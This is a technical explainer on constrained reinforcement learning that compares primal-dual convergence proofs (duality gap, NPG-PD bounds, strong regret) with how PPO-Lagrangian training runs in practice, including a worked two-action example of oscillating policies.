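# Primal-dual convergence theory and deep constrained reinforcement learning: where the proofs match training and where they do not

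## Constrained reinforcement learning and the assumptions behind its convergence proofs

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a neural network that steers a robot, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost, and the agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected cost below a fixed limit. The cost usually represents some kind of harm, such as a collision or a motor driven past its torque limit.

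The standard training method multiplies the cost by an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier, and subtracts the result from the reward. Training raises the weight when the agent's cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when the cost is below the limit. Optimisation theorists call the policy the primal variable and the multiplier the dual variable, so this procedure is called a primal-dual loop. There are several proofs that an idealised version of the loop finds the best policy within the limit, but the software that trains deep networks only approximates that version.

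### A robot among hazards

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Safety Gym, OpenAI's suite of simulated robot tasks. In one task, a small robot must drive across a flat surface to a goal. The goal moves each time the robot reaches it, so a good robot reaches many goals in an episode of 1,000 time steps. Circles on the ground mark hazards, and the simulator changes the layout at the start of each episode. The robot can drive over hazards, but each time step it spends on one adds 1 to the cost. Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25, which allows 25 time steps of contact, whether the robot stays on one hazard or crosses 25 hazards for one step each.

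A policy, written π, is the rule that turns what the robot senses into an action. Policies here are stochastic, meaning that π gives a probability for each action and the robot draws one. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and J_R(π) is its expected value under π, averaged over layouts and over the policy's own randomness. J_C(π) is the expected cost, computed the same way from the hazard contacts. With d for the cost limit, the problem reads:

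maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The limit applies only to the average cost across episodes. A policy that makes 50 contacts in half its episodes and none in the other half has an expected cost of 25 and satisfies the limit.

Constrained reinforcement learning is modelled as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A CMDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a distribution of starting states, a reward function, a cost function and a limit on the cost. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference. Theoretical papers mostly assume that the process runs forever and multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. Ray and colleagues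 instead add up the rewards over 1,000 steps without discounting.

### The multiplier as a price

The Lagrangian folds reward and cost into one number:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The robot loses λ units of reward for each contact beyond 25 and gains λ for each contact fewer than 25. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the suite, uses the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer sets the fine before training and keeps it fixed. In the constrained version, the engineer sets the acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate. Ray and colleagues prefer the constrained version for a practical reason, which is that no formula converts a desired collision rate into the right fine ahead of time. Too small a fine yields an unsafe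 agent, and too large a fine may yield one that learns nothing.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the multiplier λ works. Suppose the robot has two policies. The direct one drives across the hazards and earns a return of 24 with 50 contacts. The detour earns 10 with none. Their Lagrangian values are 24 − 25λ and 10 + 25λ. At λ = 0 the direct policy has the higher value, 24 to 10, and at λ = 1 the detour does, 35 to −1. The values are equal at λ = 0.28, where both are 17. The robot also gains 0.28 points of return per extra contact by switching from the detour to the direct policy, since the switch adds 14 points and 50 contacts.

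The link between the multiplier and the trade-off holds generally. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for the optimal multiplier λ*, tightening the limit by τ lowers the best achievable return by at least τλ*, and loosening it by τ raises that return by at most τλ*. So in a plot of best return against cost limit, λ* is the slope at the chosen limit. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) treats this slope as a measure of how restrictive a limit is. Where the curve is steep, a slightly lower limit greatly reduces the best achievable return.

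### Why the problem has no duality gap

Suppose we choose the policy π first and then the λ that minimises L. If π exceeds the limit, increasing λ drives L towards minus infinity. If π respects the limit, the minimum is at λ = 0, which leaves J_R(π). The best policy under this order is therefore the solution of the original constrained problem. Now suppose we choose λ first and then the policy that maximises L. The smallest value this maximum takes over all λ is the dual value. The primal-dual loop searches over λ, so it relies on the dual value being equal to the constrained optimum. The dual value can never be below that optimum, and the difference between them is the duality gap.

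In the example, if the robot must use only the direct policy or only the detour, the best return it can get within the cost limit is 10, from the detour. The dual value, the lowest point of the larger of the two lines, is 17, so the gap is 7. If the robot instead tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between the two policies, its expected return is 17 and its expected cost is 25, exactly at the limit, so the gap closes.

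Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that this happens in every CMDP with bounded rewards and costs in which some policy keeps strictly below the limit. The proof describes a policy by its occupation measure, the discounted frequency with which it visits each state and takes each action there:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

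Expected return and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so they are linear in ρ. The set of achievable frequencies is convex: for any two policies, a single policy can achieve any weighted average of their frequencies without choosing randomly between them at the start. In each state, it picks actions in the proportions given by the averaged frequencies. Written in terms of ρ, the constrained problem is a linear programme.

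The rest of the proof starts by averaging the frequencies of the best policies for two cost limits. The resulting policy satisfies the limit halfway between them and earns the return halfway between theirs. The best policy for that halfway limit earns at least as much, so the curve of best return against cost limit is concave, which means that it never bends upwards. A classical theorem of convex analysis then gives a zero gap, provided that a strictly feasible policy exists. Ding and colleagues treat the result as standard and trace it to both a theorem in Altman's book and Paternain's paper.

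The problem is still not convex in the weights of a neural network. Averaging two weight vectors does not average the visit frequencies of the two policies, and a network with weights halfway between those of a direct driver and a cautious one may drive neither directly nor cautiously. Ding and colleagues construct a small CMDP in which the return is not concave in the policy's parameters and the set of parameters that satisfy the constraints is not convex. Gradient ascent on the parameters is not guaranteed in general to reach a global maximum in such problems, so a convergence proof has to rely on something other than convexity in the parameters.

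*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) interprets the zero gap optimistically, arguing that constrained learning is essentially no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from the search for the right multipliers. In the two-policy example, however, the direct policy, the detour and the coin toss all score 17 at the correct multiplier of 0.28. That multiplier guarantees the right value, but an agent that uses it to maximise L may still end up with 50 contacts.

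Networks also cannot represent every policy, and Paternain and colleagues work out what this costs. Suppose that for any policy there are network weights whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in every state, with the differences summed over actions. The dual value for networks then falls short of the true optimum by at most

(B_R + λ_ε B_C) ε / (1 − γ),

where B_R and B_C bound the reward and cost of a single step and λ_ε is the optimal multiplier of a slightly tightened problem. With γ = 0.99 the last factor multiplies the error by 100, which is the price of applying a slightly wrong policy over and over.

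Their 2019 experiment illustrates both parts of the theory on a grid with two bridges. The shorter route to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm found the exact best response to each multiplier, the duality gap practically vanished. When a single policy-gradient step replaced that algorithm, the gap shrank more slowly and settled near zero. Grouping states into coarser blocks widened the gap, and with the coarsest blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy.

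The same paper includes the caveat that most networks used in practice output only the mean of a distribution over actions, sometimes with its variance, and so do not closely approximate every possible policy. For example, if a hazard lies straight ahead, a policy might swerve left half the time and right half the time, but a single bell curve centred between the two would mostly send the robot forward.

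The theorem also requires one fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap, in which a transition probability is known only to lie in a range and the policy must do well in the worst case. The gap returns to zero when the range shrinks to a point. The gap probably arises because the worst case changes with the policy, so return and cost are no longer linear in one set of visit frequencies.

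### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

Paternain and colleagues' algorithm solves a complete reinforcement learning problem, to within a fixed error, every time it changes the multiplier, which is far too slow for deep networks. PPO-Lagrangian makes only a limited policy update between multiplier changes. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that trains on freshly collected data and removes the incentive for large policy changes in each round. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* and SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* document two open-source implementations. One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian runs as follows.

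1. **Collect episodes.** The current policy drives the robot for a fixed number of steps, and a buffer stores states, actions, rewards and costs. An example configuration in OmniSafe uses 20,000 steps per iteration, which is 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, and 10 million steps in all. The loop therefore turns 500 times.

2. **Update the multiplier.** The program reads the mean episode cost Ĵ_C from its log and sets λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_C − d)), where η is the multiplier's learning rate. If the robot averaged 50 contacts against a limit of 25 and η were 0.01, λ would rise by 0.25. An average of 10 contacts in the next round would bring it down by 0.15. The clip at zero matters because a negative price would pay the robot for touching hazards.

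3. **Update the policy.** Two further networks, the reward critic and the cost critic, predict future reward and future cost. Comparing their predictions with what happened gives each action two scores. The reward advantage A_R estimates how much more reward the action brings than the policy's average behaviour in that state, and the cost advantage A_C does the same for cost. PPO then makes actions with a high combined advantage more probable:

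   A = (A_R − λ A_C) / (1 + λ).

4. **Refit the critics.** The program trains the cost critic and the reward critic on the new data, so that their predictions follow the changed policy.

Dividing by 1 + λ in the third step keeps the size of the update roughly steady as λ grows. For example, if an action has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3, its combined score is about 0.9 at λ = 0.28, so PPO makes it more likely, but −0.5 at λ = 1, so PPO makes it less likely. As λ grows without bound, the reward term vanishes and the policy learns only to avoid cost. SafePO starts with λ = 0.001, so its first updates depend almost entirely on reward. PPO also limits the update separately. With SafePO's setting of 0.2, the objective stops rewarding further increases in a good action's probability once it has grown by more than 20% within the round.

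The order of the policy and multiplier updates is a matter of convention. The mathematical part of OmniSafe's documentation puts the multiplier update after the policy update, whereas the code performs it first. Because the updates repeat in a loop, the order only determines whether the policy trains with a multiplier updated from the current batch or the previous one. The critics and the multiplier also use different measures of cost. In SafePO, the critics discount future costs with γ = 0.99, while the multiplier update uses the undiscounted total for the episode.

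### Strict feasibility and the five assumptions

The zero-gap theorem assumes the Slater condition, which requires some policy π̄ to keep strictly below the limit. Formally, J_C(π̄) ≤ d − ξ for some ξ > 0, called the Slater margin. A robot that starts outside every hazard and stays parked has zero contacts, which gives the largest possible margin, 25. Ding and colleagues call the condition mild because engineers usually know of some cautious policy that meets it.

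The margin does more than guarantee that the problem has a solution. It caps the optimal price. At λ* the best value of the Lagrangian equals the constrained optimum J_R*, and the cautious policy cannot beat it, so J_R* ≥ J_R(π̄) + λ*ξ. Rearranged,

λ* ≤ (J_R* − J_R(π̄)) / ξ.

In the two-policy example, the detour has a return of 10 and a margin of 25 contacts, so the bound is (17 − 10)/25 = 0.28, which equals λ*. If the detour's margin were only 1 contact, the bound would be 7. A proof that keeps λ inside a fixed interval can use this bound to choose an interval that contains λ*, but doing so requires a value for the margin ξ.

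Most of the guarantees, including the main theorem of Ding and colleagues for their natural policy gradient primal-dual method, concern an average over the whole run. If π_1, …, π_T are the policies that training passes through, the theorem bounds their average shortfall in return. It also bounds the positive part of

(1/T) Σ_t (J_C(π_t) − d),

the signed average violation, in which cautious policies cancel out violating ones. A run that alternated between 50 contacts and none would have a signed average violation of zero. A mixture policy turns this average into something a robot can execute: it draws one of the T saved policies at random before each episode and follows it, as in the coin toss above. The last iterate, the policy that exists when training stops, may behave quite differently.

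The table sets the five assumptions of this kind of proof beside what PPO-Lagrangian software does.

| Assumption | In the proofs | In the deep implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | The main theorem takes the value and gradient of every policy as known; versions based on samples add error terms. | Two learned critics and a batch of episodes supply estimates. |
| Strict feasibility | Some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. | The user enters a limit, 25 by default in SafePO, and the multiplier code runs no feasibility check. |
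| Known Slater margin | The algorithm keeps λ in an interval whose upper end is inversely proportional to ξ. | OmniSafe clips λ at zero and by default sets no upper bound. |
| Averaged policies | The bounds hold for the average over all T policies. | Training overwrites one network, and the user normally deploys the last iterate. |
| Prescribed step sizes | The number of actions, the discount factor and T determine both step sizes. | The user picks the learning rates by hand, and SafePO passes the multiplier's through the Adam optimiser. |

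## A convergence theorem with the numbers of a real training run put in

Ding and colleagues call their algorithm natural policy gradient primal-dual, or NPG-PD. Like PPO-Lagrangian, it makes one policy update and one multiplier update per round, but it uses exact values where PPO-Lagrangian uses estimates. Their theorem has explicit constants, so we can substitute the settings of a benchmark run and calculate what it guarantees.

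### The two updates

The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions. The policy stores one number θ(s, a) for each state-action pair and uses the softmax function to compute the probability π(a|s), which is exp θ(s, a) divided by the sum of exp θ(s, a′) over all actions a′ available in s. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so with γ = 0.99 their discounted sums lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

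Ding and colleagues write the constraint as a utility that must stay above a threshold. In terms of cost, round t consists of

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η₁ F⁺ ∇L(π_t, λ_t),

λ_{t+1} = Proj[λ_t + η₂ (J_C(π_t) − d)].

The multiplier update is the one in PPO-Lagrangian with an upper bound added. Proj moves any value outside the interval [0, 2/((1 − γ)ξ)] to the nearer end. In the policy update, ∇L is the gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to θ, and F⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the action probabilities react to each parameter. An ordinary gradient weights each state by how often the current policy visits it, so the policy changes slowly in states it rarely reaches. The factor F⁺ cancels those weights and leaves a simple rule for the probabilities:

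π_{t+1}(a|s) = π_t(a|s) · exp(η₁ A(s, a) / (1 − γ)) / Z(s),

where A = A_R − λ_t A_C is the combined advantage and Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. In online learning this rule goes by the name of multiplicative weights.

The prescribed policy step size is η₁ = 2 log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. Suppose the robot can only turn left or right, and turning left has a combined advantage 0.01 higher than turning right. With γ = 0.99, one update multiplies the odds of turning left by 4. If the difference is 0.1, the factor is about a million. With PPO in SafePO, by comparison, the incentive to make an action more likely ends once its probability has risen by 20% in a round.

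The interval for λ comes from the Slater margin ξ. Two policies can differ in return by at most 1/(1 − γ), so the optimal multiplier is at most 1/((1 − γ)ξ). The interval runs from 0 to twice that bound, which is 200 when γ = 0.99 and ξ = 1.

### What the theorem guarantees

With η₂ = 2(1 − γ)/√T as the multiplier's step size, T rounds of NPG-PD satisfy

(1/T) Σ_t (J_R* − J_R(π_t)) ≤ 7 / ((1 − γ)² √T),

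[(1/T) Σ_t (J_C(π_t) − d)]₊ ≤ (2/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1 − γ)² √T),

where [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The average return approaches the best return that any policy can earn within the limit, even though the problem is not convex in θ.

Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions. Ding and colleagues also analyse the ordinary policy gradient, with a table of probabilities in place of the softmax. The bound is much weaker without the natural gradient. It shrinks only as 1/T^(1/4), grows in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions, and contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁶. At γ = 0.99 this factor is 10¹², compared with 10⁴ for NPG-PD. The ordinary method must also start from a policy that already earns at least the optimal constrained return.

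### The proof as a game between two players

The proof treats the loop as a repeated game. One player picks the policy to maximize the Lagrangian, and the other picks the multiplier to minimize it. A player's regret is the gap between its score and the score of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If both players' average regrets shrink toward zero, the average return and cost approach those of a solution to the constrained problem.

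For the policy player, the fixed choice is the optimal policy π*. An identity called the performance difference lemma expresses the shortfall of π_t as an average of its advantages, taken over the states that π* visits and the actions that π* takes there. Those states are the same in every round, so the problem splits into a separate choice among actions in each state, and multiplicative weights has low regret for exactly this kind of choice. A policy that starts with equal probabilities is at most log|A| away from π*, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the updates can only use up that distance once. The result is

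(1/T) Σ_t [(J_R* − J_R(π_t)) + λ_t (J_C(π_t) − J_C(π*))] ≤ log|A|/(η₁T) + 1/((1 − γ)²T) + 2η₂/(1 − γ)³.

The last term is there because the multiplier changes from round to round. Each policy update improves J_R − λ_t J_C at the current λ_t, but neither the return nor the cost has to improve on its own.

The multiplier player follows projected gradient descent, which has a standard regret bound. For every fixed λ in the interval,

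(1/T) Σ_t (λ − λ_t)(J_C(π_t) − d) ≤ λ²/(2η₂T) + η₂/(2(1 − γ)²).

We add the two inequalities. The terms in λ_t can be dropped because π* satisfies the limit, so the average reward gap plus λ times the signed average violation is at most the sum of the right-hand sides. Setting λ = 0 gives the theorem's bound on reward.

The bound on violation needs one more step, because policies that break the limit can have a return above J_R*. Their reward gap is then negative and could cancel the penalty for the violation. Ding and colleagues rule this out using the fact that the best achievable return is a concave function of the cost limit. Some single policy has exactly the average return and average cost of the run. If its cost exceeds the limit by v, its return can exceed J_R* by at most λ*v. At the top of the interval, the penalty is at least 2λ* per unit of violation, so at least half of it remains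 after subtracting the extra return, and v must be small.

### Five hundred updates

With γ = 0.99 and ξ = 1, the violation bound is 60,000/√T and the reward bound is 70,000/√T. The table starts from OmniSafe's example run of 500 updates and extends it.

| Updates T | Environment steps at 20,000 per update | Bound on signed average violation | Bound on average reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 million | 2,683 | 3,130 |
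| 1,000 | 20 million | 1,897 | 2,214 |
| 360,000 | 7.2 billion | 100 | 117 |
| 3.6 billion | 72 trillion | 1 | 1.2 |

The discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative about violation until T passes 360,000, 720 times the length of the run. Even a bound of 1 is loose for Safety Gym. If contacts are spread evenly over the episode, a limit of 25 per 1,000 steps corresponds to a discounted cost of 2.5, so a violation of 1 exceeds the limit by 40%.

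PPO takes many gradient steps within each round, but the multiplier stays fixed during them, so a round is a closer match to an iteration of the theorem than a gradient step is. Counting gradient steps instead would hardly matter, because even if every round counted as 10,000 updates, the bound would be 27, more than ten times the limit.

Some of the looseness comes from rounding. Substituting the prescribed step sizes into the last line of the proof gives a violation bound of about 10,400/√T, six times smaller than the theorem's. This bound is 465 after 500 updates and falls to 1 after 108 million. The term λ²/(2η₂T) contributes 10,000 of the 10,400, because the multiplier is allowed to range over an interval 200 wide. With the prescribed η₂, the multiplier moves by at most 2/√T per update, so it could not get beyond 45 in a run of 500 updates.

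At ξ = 1, the factor 2/ξ + 4ξ is 6, close to its minimum of 5.7 at ξ = 0.71. A larger margin does not worsen the bound, despite the term 4ξ, because a policy with a margin of 2.5 also has a margin of 0.71, and the user may use the smaller number in the bound. A small margin makes the bound much larger. If the most cautious policy stays only 0.01 below the limit, the bound is about 2,000,000/√T, and bringing it down to 1 takes 4 trillion updates.

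All these figures assume a lookup table and exact gradients. Ding and colleagues also prove a version with sampled gradients for a broad class of smooth policies, which can include neural networks. This version keeps the 1/√T rate but replaces 1/(1 − γ)² with 1/(1 − γ)⁴ in the violation bound, so for ξ = 1 the leading term is at least 400 million/√T. The bound also has a term that does not shrink with T, equal to 30,000 · √ε_bias. Here ε_bias is an upper bound on the mean squared error of the best fit to the advantages using the policy's gradient features, measured in the states that the optimal policy visits. To keep this term below 1, ε_bias must be under about one billionth.

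### What a vacuous bound does and does not show

The violation bound for 500 updates is vacuous, meaning that it exceeds the largest value the violation can take. Every possible run satisfies it, including one in which the robot sits on a hazard from the first step to the last.

Five hundred updates may still be enough. The theorem has to hold for every CMDP with rewards and costs between 0 and 1, including ones constructed to defeat the algorithm, and a particular robot task may be far easier than the worst of them. The experiments in Ding and colleagues' 2023 paper suggest as much. Those experiments used the sampled version of NPG-PD to train six simulated walking robots under a speed limit, with three random seeds for each method. On the Ant and Humanoid robots, NPG-PD earned more reward than four other methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, at similar cost. On the Hopper, early oscillations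 slowed it down.

The theorem cannot explain results like these at run lengths anywhere near that of the OmniSafe example, because it would also hold if training had failed. It does establish that the idealised loop has no bad local optimum to get stuck in, and that four times as many updates are enough to halve the bound. It is a less reliable guide to which settings matter, because an upper bound can grow with a quantity that does not make training harder. For example, the term 4ξ would imply that a more cautious fallback policy makes the problem harder.

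### How a signed average hides violations

A bound of zero on the signed average violation would still permit a dangerous run. Suppose training passes through four policies with expected costs of 45, 5, 40 and 10 contacts, and the limit is 25. The differences from the limit are +20, −20, +15 and −15, which average to zero even though two of the four policies far exceed the limit.

Cumulative violation counts only the positive parts:

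Σ_t [J_C(π_t) − d]₊.

In the example, the cumulative violation is 20 + 15 = 35 contacts. If the same pattern repeats for 500 updates, it grows to 4,375, while the signed average stays at zero. The mixture policy has an expected cost of exactly 25. The last iterate has a cost of 10 if training stops at the end of a cycle and 40 if it stops one update earlier.

Ding and colleagues also show that training against a slightly stricter limit can bring the signed average violation to zero or below. This shifts the average by a small amount but does not stop the violations of individual policies from swinging around it.

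Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) raise two practical objections to the mixture policy in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. It requires storing every policy from the run, and its constraint guarantee holds only in expectation over the random draw of a policy, so the policy that controls the robot in a given episode may violate the limit badly.

Gains and losses in return can cancel across episodes, just as they can for cost. A policy that breaks the limit may earn more than the constrained optimum, and an overly cautious one earns less. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) note in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that a learner alternating between the two could have zero regret on both return and cost while being unsafe in every second episode. They attribute the problem to the algorithms, whose policies oscillate around the solution, so a sharper analysis of the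 same updates would not remove it.

To check that this happens in practice, they generated a random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, and a constraint that conflicted with the reward. A plain primal-dual method did better than their own on the signed measures, but its individual policies kept violating the constraint throughout training. Changing its learning rate changed the speed of the oscillations but did not make them smaller.

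### Bounds that forbid cancellation

Strong regret is the version of regret that counts only positive parts. When a bound on cumulative violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes K, the share of seriously unsafe episodes must shrink to zero as K grows. For example, if the total is at most C√K, at most C√K/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. In 2020 Yonathan Efroni, Shie Mannor and Matteo Pirotta obtained such bounds with linear programming, which takes a lot of computation when there are many states, and left open whether Lagrangian methods could match them. Later work mostly studies a harder setting than NPG-PD's exact one, in which the learner does not know the environment and has to explore it, and violations during exploration count.

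Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a partial answer. Their method adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian, which damps the oscillation, and both its strong regret in reward and its cumulative violation grow as √K, up to logarithmic factors. The requirements are heavy:

- The method works only for finite tables of states and actions and episodes of fixed length.
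- The user must supply a strictly feasible policy and a lower bound on its margin. NPG-PD needs the margin but not the policy.
- Training begins by running that safe policy repeatedly to learn a model of the environment. The number of such episodes scales with the fourth power of the episode length divided by the square of the margin. For 1,000-step episodes and a margin of 25 contacts, that ratio alone is 1.6 billion.
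- Each later episode requires an inner solver, which works through a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems. With the step sizes and accuracies in the proof, the bound on the length of that series grows with the fifth power of the episode number.

The 2024 method of Müller and colleagues needs no safe policy, preliminary phase or inner solver. It is a primal-dual loop with one policy update and one multiplier update per episode, and it damps the oscillation by adding an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic term in λ. It still needs a finite table, a fixed episode length and the Slater margin, which enters both the step size and the upper limit on λ. Its bound on strong regret is also much weaker, growing as K^0.93. Halving the average violation per episode takes more than 16,000 times as many episodes under this bound, compared with four times as many under a √K bound.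 Müller and colleagues regard their prescribed settings as too pessimistic. The benefit took many episodes to appear with those settings, so they tuned the parameters by hand for the simulation described above.

Later that year, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, recovered the √K rate for a primal-dual method without an inner solver. Their multiplier switches between two values instead of changing gradually. It is 0 when an optimistic estimate of the current policy's cost is within the limit and (L + 1)/ρ otherwise, where L is the episode length and ρ is the largest Slater margin that any policy achieves. For 1,000-step episodes and a margin of 25, the two values are 0 and about 40.

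The larger value is high enough that, in every episode, the current policy's Lagrangian score is at most the constrained optimum, apart from estimation error, even if that policy breaks the limit. This removes the cancellation, because a violating policy can no longer build up a surplus that offsets a later loss. NPG-PD's proof lacks this property because its λ_t depends on past violations and may be far too low for the current policy.

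The method of Stradi and colleagues also takes the margin ρ as an input and assumes a finite table. At the scale of a benchmark, its bound is no more useful than NPG-PD's. The bound on violation grows with the number of states times the cube of the episode length, and the analysis counts a state separately at each time step. For 1,000-step episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound takes more than 10¹⁸ episodes to fall below the largest possible violation.

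A small cumulative violation means that most policies in a run are nearly safe, but the last one may not be. Müller and colleagues' 2024 analysis covers the last policy. With exact values, their method needs on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ updates to bring both that policy's shortfall in return and its violation below ε. For discounted problems, Lu and colleagues reduced the requirement to about 1/ε^3.5 in 2026. At ε = 0.1, leaving out constants, this reduces the number of updates from 10 billion to about 3,200. NPG-PD has no comparable guarantee, and in their test its policies kept oscillating on a problem with only two actions.

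## A two-action problem in which the average converges and the latest policy does not

With only two actions, we can work out the oscillation by hand. In each round, an agent chooses action A, which has reward 1 and cost 1, or action B, which has reward 0 and cost 0. Its expected cost per round must not exceed 0.5. This is a bandit problem, meaning that the agent faces the same decision every round and its choice has no effect on later rounds.

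If p is the probability of choosing A, the expected reward and the expected cost both equal p. The best policy within the limit is an even mix, p = 0.5. Always choosing B keeps the expected cost 0.5 below the limit, so Slater's condition holds with a wide margin. The agent knows every reward and cost exactly, so estimation errors do not affect what follows.

### The right multiplier does not pick out the right policy

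The Lagrangian of the bandit is

L(p, λ) = p − λ(p − 0.5) = (1 − λ)p + λ/2.

The best response is to always choose A when λ is below 1 and to always choose B when λ is above 1. At the optimal multiplier, λ* = 1, every policy scores 0.5, so knowing λ* is not enough to find the right policy, as in the example of the direct policy and the detour.

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-state example whose only optimal policy takes one of the two actions in the first state with probability 2/3. For any fixed multiplier, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, which always has a deterministic solution. Standard methods typically return one, but no deterministic policy is optimal for the constrained problem here. The probability of 2/3 depends on how often episodes start in each state, so no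 single policy is optimal for every starting distribution.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives a more practical example. An agent patrolling three regions must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them, and as much of the remaining time as possible in the other. Choosing at random between the two moves available in each region solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that an agent learns this policy.

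The remedy proposed there is to keep updating the multiplier after training. The policy takes λ as an extra input, and λ rises and falls with the measured shortfall. In the long run, the agent's behaviour then meets the constraints with probability one, and its average return is close to the optimum, with a gap at most proportional to the multiplier's step size. In the bandit, such an agent would alternate between stretches of A and B. That may be acceptable for a limit on energy use, where only the total matters, but it is harder to accept for collisions.

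### Closed orbits

Let θ be the log-odds of A, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that p = σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At a multiplier of λ, action A has an advantage of 1 − λ over B. NPG-PD therefore adds η₁(1 − λ) to θ in each round, and it adds η₂(p − 0.5) to λ. When the steps are very small, the rates of change are

θ′ = η₁(1 − λ),

λ′ = η₂(σ(θ) − ½).

Suppose λ starts below 1. Action A's reward then exceeds its penalty, so p rises above one half and λ starts to climb. When λ reaches 1, its correct value, p is at its highest. The cost is still above the limit, so λ keeps climbing, and p starts to fall. When p gets back to one half, λ is at its peak, so p keeps falling. Both variables oscillate because each is changing fastest when it reaches its equilibrium value.

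As with a frictionless pendulum, one quantity stays constant throughout the motion:

H = η₂[ln(1 + e^θ) − θ/2] + η₁(λ − 1)²/2.

To check this, we differentiate H. Its first part changes at the rate η₂(σ(θ) − ½) · η₁(1 − λ), and its second part at the rate η₁(λ − 1) · η₂(σ(θ) − ½). These rates cancel, so H stays constant. Both parts of H have their minimum at the optimum, θ = 0 and λ = 1, and grow without limit away from it. The curves of constant H are therefore closed loops around the optimum, and a run that starts away from the optimum circles it forever. With equal step sizes, an even starting mix and a starting multiplier of zero, p swings between 0.10 and 0.90 and λ between 0 and 2.

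Over one full turn, θ returns to its starting value, so 1 − λ averages zero and the multiplier λ averages 1. The multiplier also returns to its starting value, so p averages one half. The average reward and average cost are therefore exactly optimal, although the policy itself is optimal only at the two instants in each turn when p passes through one half.

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves a general version for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It covers a family of continuous-time learning rules that includes multiplicative weights. If the game has an equilibrium in which every player uses all of its actions, a quantity of the same form as H stays constant, and almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Each player's average regret still shrinks in proportion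 to 1/t. The proof for NPG-PD also bounds regret, and a regret bound alone does not show whether the loop settles or cycles forever.

### Finite steps spiral outwards

Real training takes steps of finite size. If both updates use the old values of θ and λ, each step moves along the tangent to the current orbit. Because the orbits are convex curves, each step ends on a larger orbit and increases H. Near the optimum, in suitably scaled coordinates, one step multiplies the distance to the optimum by √(1 + η₁η₂/4). Smaller steps slow this growth but do not reverse it.

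The table shows a run with both step sizes set to 0.5, starting from an even mix of the two actions and a multiplier of 0.5. The last column is the average expected cost of all policies up to and including that round.

| Round | Probability of A (= expected cost) | Multiplier λ | Average cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| 14 | 0.44 | 1.72 | 0.66 |
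| 21 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 28 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| 35 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 0.54 |
| 42 | 0.55 | 2.34 | 0.59 |
| 49 | 0.03 | 1.33 | 0.52 |

After 50 rounds the average cost is within 0.02 of the limit, but the swings in the policy have grown. In the first turn of the spiral p ranges from 0.14 to 0.78, and in the next from 0.02 to 0.93. At round 28 the multiplier λ would have gone slightly negative, but the projection set it to zero. The projection eventually stops the spiral from widening, because λ stays at zero until p is back above one half, so each later turn begins from nearly the same place.

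The run then repeats a cycle of about 33 rounds. Clipping lowers the average cost because it discards part of the slack built up in low-cost rounds. With these large steps, the long-run average settles near 0.44, so the agent gives up some reward. Smaller steps bring the average closer to 0.5, which is one reason η₂ in the NPG-PD theorem shrinks as the planned number of rounds increases.

Updating the multiplier before the policy, as OmniSafe's code does, stops the iterates from spiraling outward near the optimum, but they still do not converge. With small steps, they circle the optimum at a roughly constant distance.

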